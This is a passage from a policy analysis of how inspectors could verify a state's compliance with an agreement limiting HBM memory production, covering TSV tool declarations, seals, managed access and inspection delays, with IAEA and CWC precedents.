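The TSV step gives the longest warning if the maker has to buy tools and the state must report the order. Under a similar rule in nuclear safeguards, states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must submit preliminary design information to the IAEA as soon as they decide to build or modify a nuclear facility. A memory agreement could require the same for any new TSV etcher. This requirement would not help much in case A, because the maker has nothing to order.

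Stacking requires the most distinctive tools, but inspectors who visit only declared stacking sites will miss any undeclared one. Even at a declared site, they get only a short warning unless they learn of the tool orders.

Inspectors at the last point, where HBM stacks are joined to processors, would be too late to stop a state from making HBM, but they could still stop the state from using it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need, so there may be relatively few sites to watch. But the states most likely to cheat would probably have their own packaging lines. They could also store the stacks, leave the agreement, and then join the stacks to processors all at once.

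Several of these checks together would be harder to evade than any one of them. If a state moved the TSV step to a secret site, its declared fab would still have to ship wafers with an HBM layout, which a check at the exit could find. If it made the vias at the declared fab and hid only the stacking, inspectors at the fab could find wafers with thousands of buried vias. Counting stacks at the processor packaging line would provide a further check on HBM from undeclared plants.

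### Sealing or removing idle TSV tools

A commodity plant with idle TSV tools is the hardest case for timing, so it makes sense to deal with the tools directly. The IAEA lists the "essential equipment" for each nuclear facility. It considers the facility capable of operating from the time this equipment arrives until inspectors verify that the operator has removed it or made it inoperable, which takes more than turning it off. Under the same rule, a memory plant with working via etchers would count as a potential HBM plant whatever it was making.

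Removing the tools would turn a case A plant into a case B plant. By the estimates for established makers, the time to the first stacks would rise from 6–7 months to 13–19 months. The state could undo much of this delay by keeping the tools in a warehouse, so inspectors would need to track them to another declared plant or watch them being destroyed. Removing the other specialised tools, such as temporary bonders, would also help if the plant had no permitted use for them.

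Seals are cheaper and easier to reverse, but they only reveal a violation and don't slow it down. A state could start its HBM wafers with the seals intact, break the seals about three months later when the wafers reached the TSV step, and finish the first stacks three or four months after that. Inspectors who checked the seals every three months would normally find the broken one before the stacks were finished, but with little time to spare, and on the fastest schedule they might be too late. Seals or cameras that reported tampering remotely would solve most of this problem, and the IAEA already uses equipment that sends data from nuclear plants to its headquarters.

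Inspectors would need to seal few machines, because a plant needs few via etchers, but they would have difficulty deciding which ones are idle. Sealing the via etchers at a plant that makes stacked server memory would stop legitimate production. Inspectors could instead count the wafers that pass through each etcher and check a sample of them for HBM.

Memory companies would also object to losing the option to switch back, which SK hynix had good reason to value in 2026. An agreement could let a company reopen its tools after giving notice and declaring the new production. Giving notice would delay an honest company somewhat, but the delay would rarely need to be as burdensome as replacing the tools.

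### Trade secrets and managed access

Memory makers have good reasons to keep inspectors out, since an inspector could pass their recipes, yields or via layouts to a competitor. Harack and colleagues say that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks a formal verification protocol partly for a similar reason. Inspectors would have to gather information on civilian biotechnology, perhaps including trade secrets.

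The usual answer is managed access, in which the host and inspectors agree on limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The protocol between Britain and the IAEA, published by the UK government (2024), obliges the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also requires activities under the protocol to be as infrequent and limited as their purpose allows. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one state request a challenge inspection at a site in another. During the inspection, the host can cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to limit their chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present.

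That last idea could work well for memory. An infrared instrument could examine a die and report only whether it had more than 1,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs), so the company would not have to reveal their exact number or positions. Both sides would need to trust the instrument. The test would also miss wafers that hadn't reached the TSV step and any top dies made without TSVs.

Inspectors could check for those wafers using software that compares the die's layout with a reference image, stored at the plant under both sides' seals, and reports only whether the two match. But if the state supplied a false reference, with gaps for vias in what it called a DDR5 die, every HBM wafer would match. A human expert would therefore have to examine each reference image at least once, and the company would have to accept that disclosure.

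The host may also want to close some rooms, which would hinder inspections of tools more than inspections of wafers. A small room could hide the via etchers, but HBM wafers would normally share almost all their other steps with the other wafers and return to the main line for wiring. Inspectors who could pick boxes of wafers anywhere on the main line would still have a good chance of finding the HBM wafers. If the closed area contained a complete small production line, sampling outside it would find nothing. IAEA rules allow a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, where inspectors can check what goes in and comes out. Inspectors at a fab could similarly count wafers into the closed area and examine them as they left.

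Letting the host delay inspectors may be the most damaging concession. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection can take up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site, though within 12 hours it must start recording the vehicles that leave. That is ample time to move a few hundred boxes of wafers. Inspectors would need to watch the exits from the moment they asked for access and search whatever left, including small packages.
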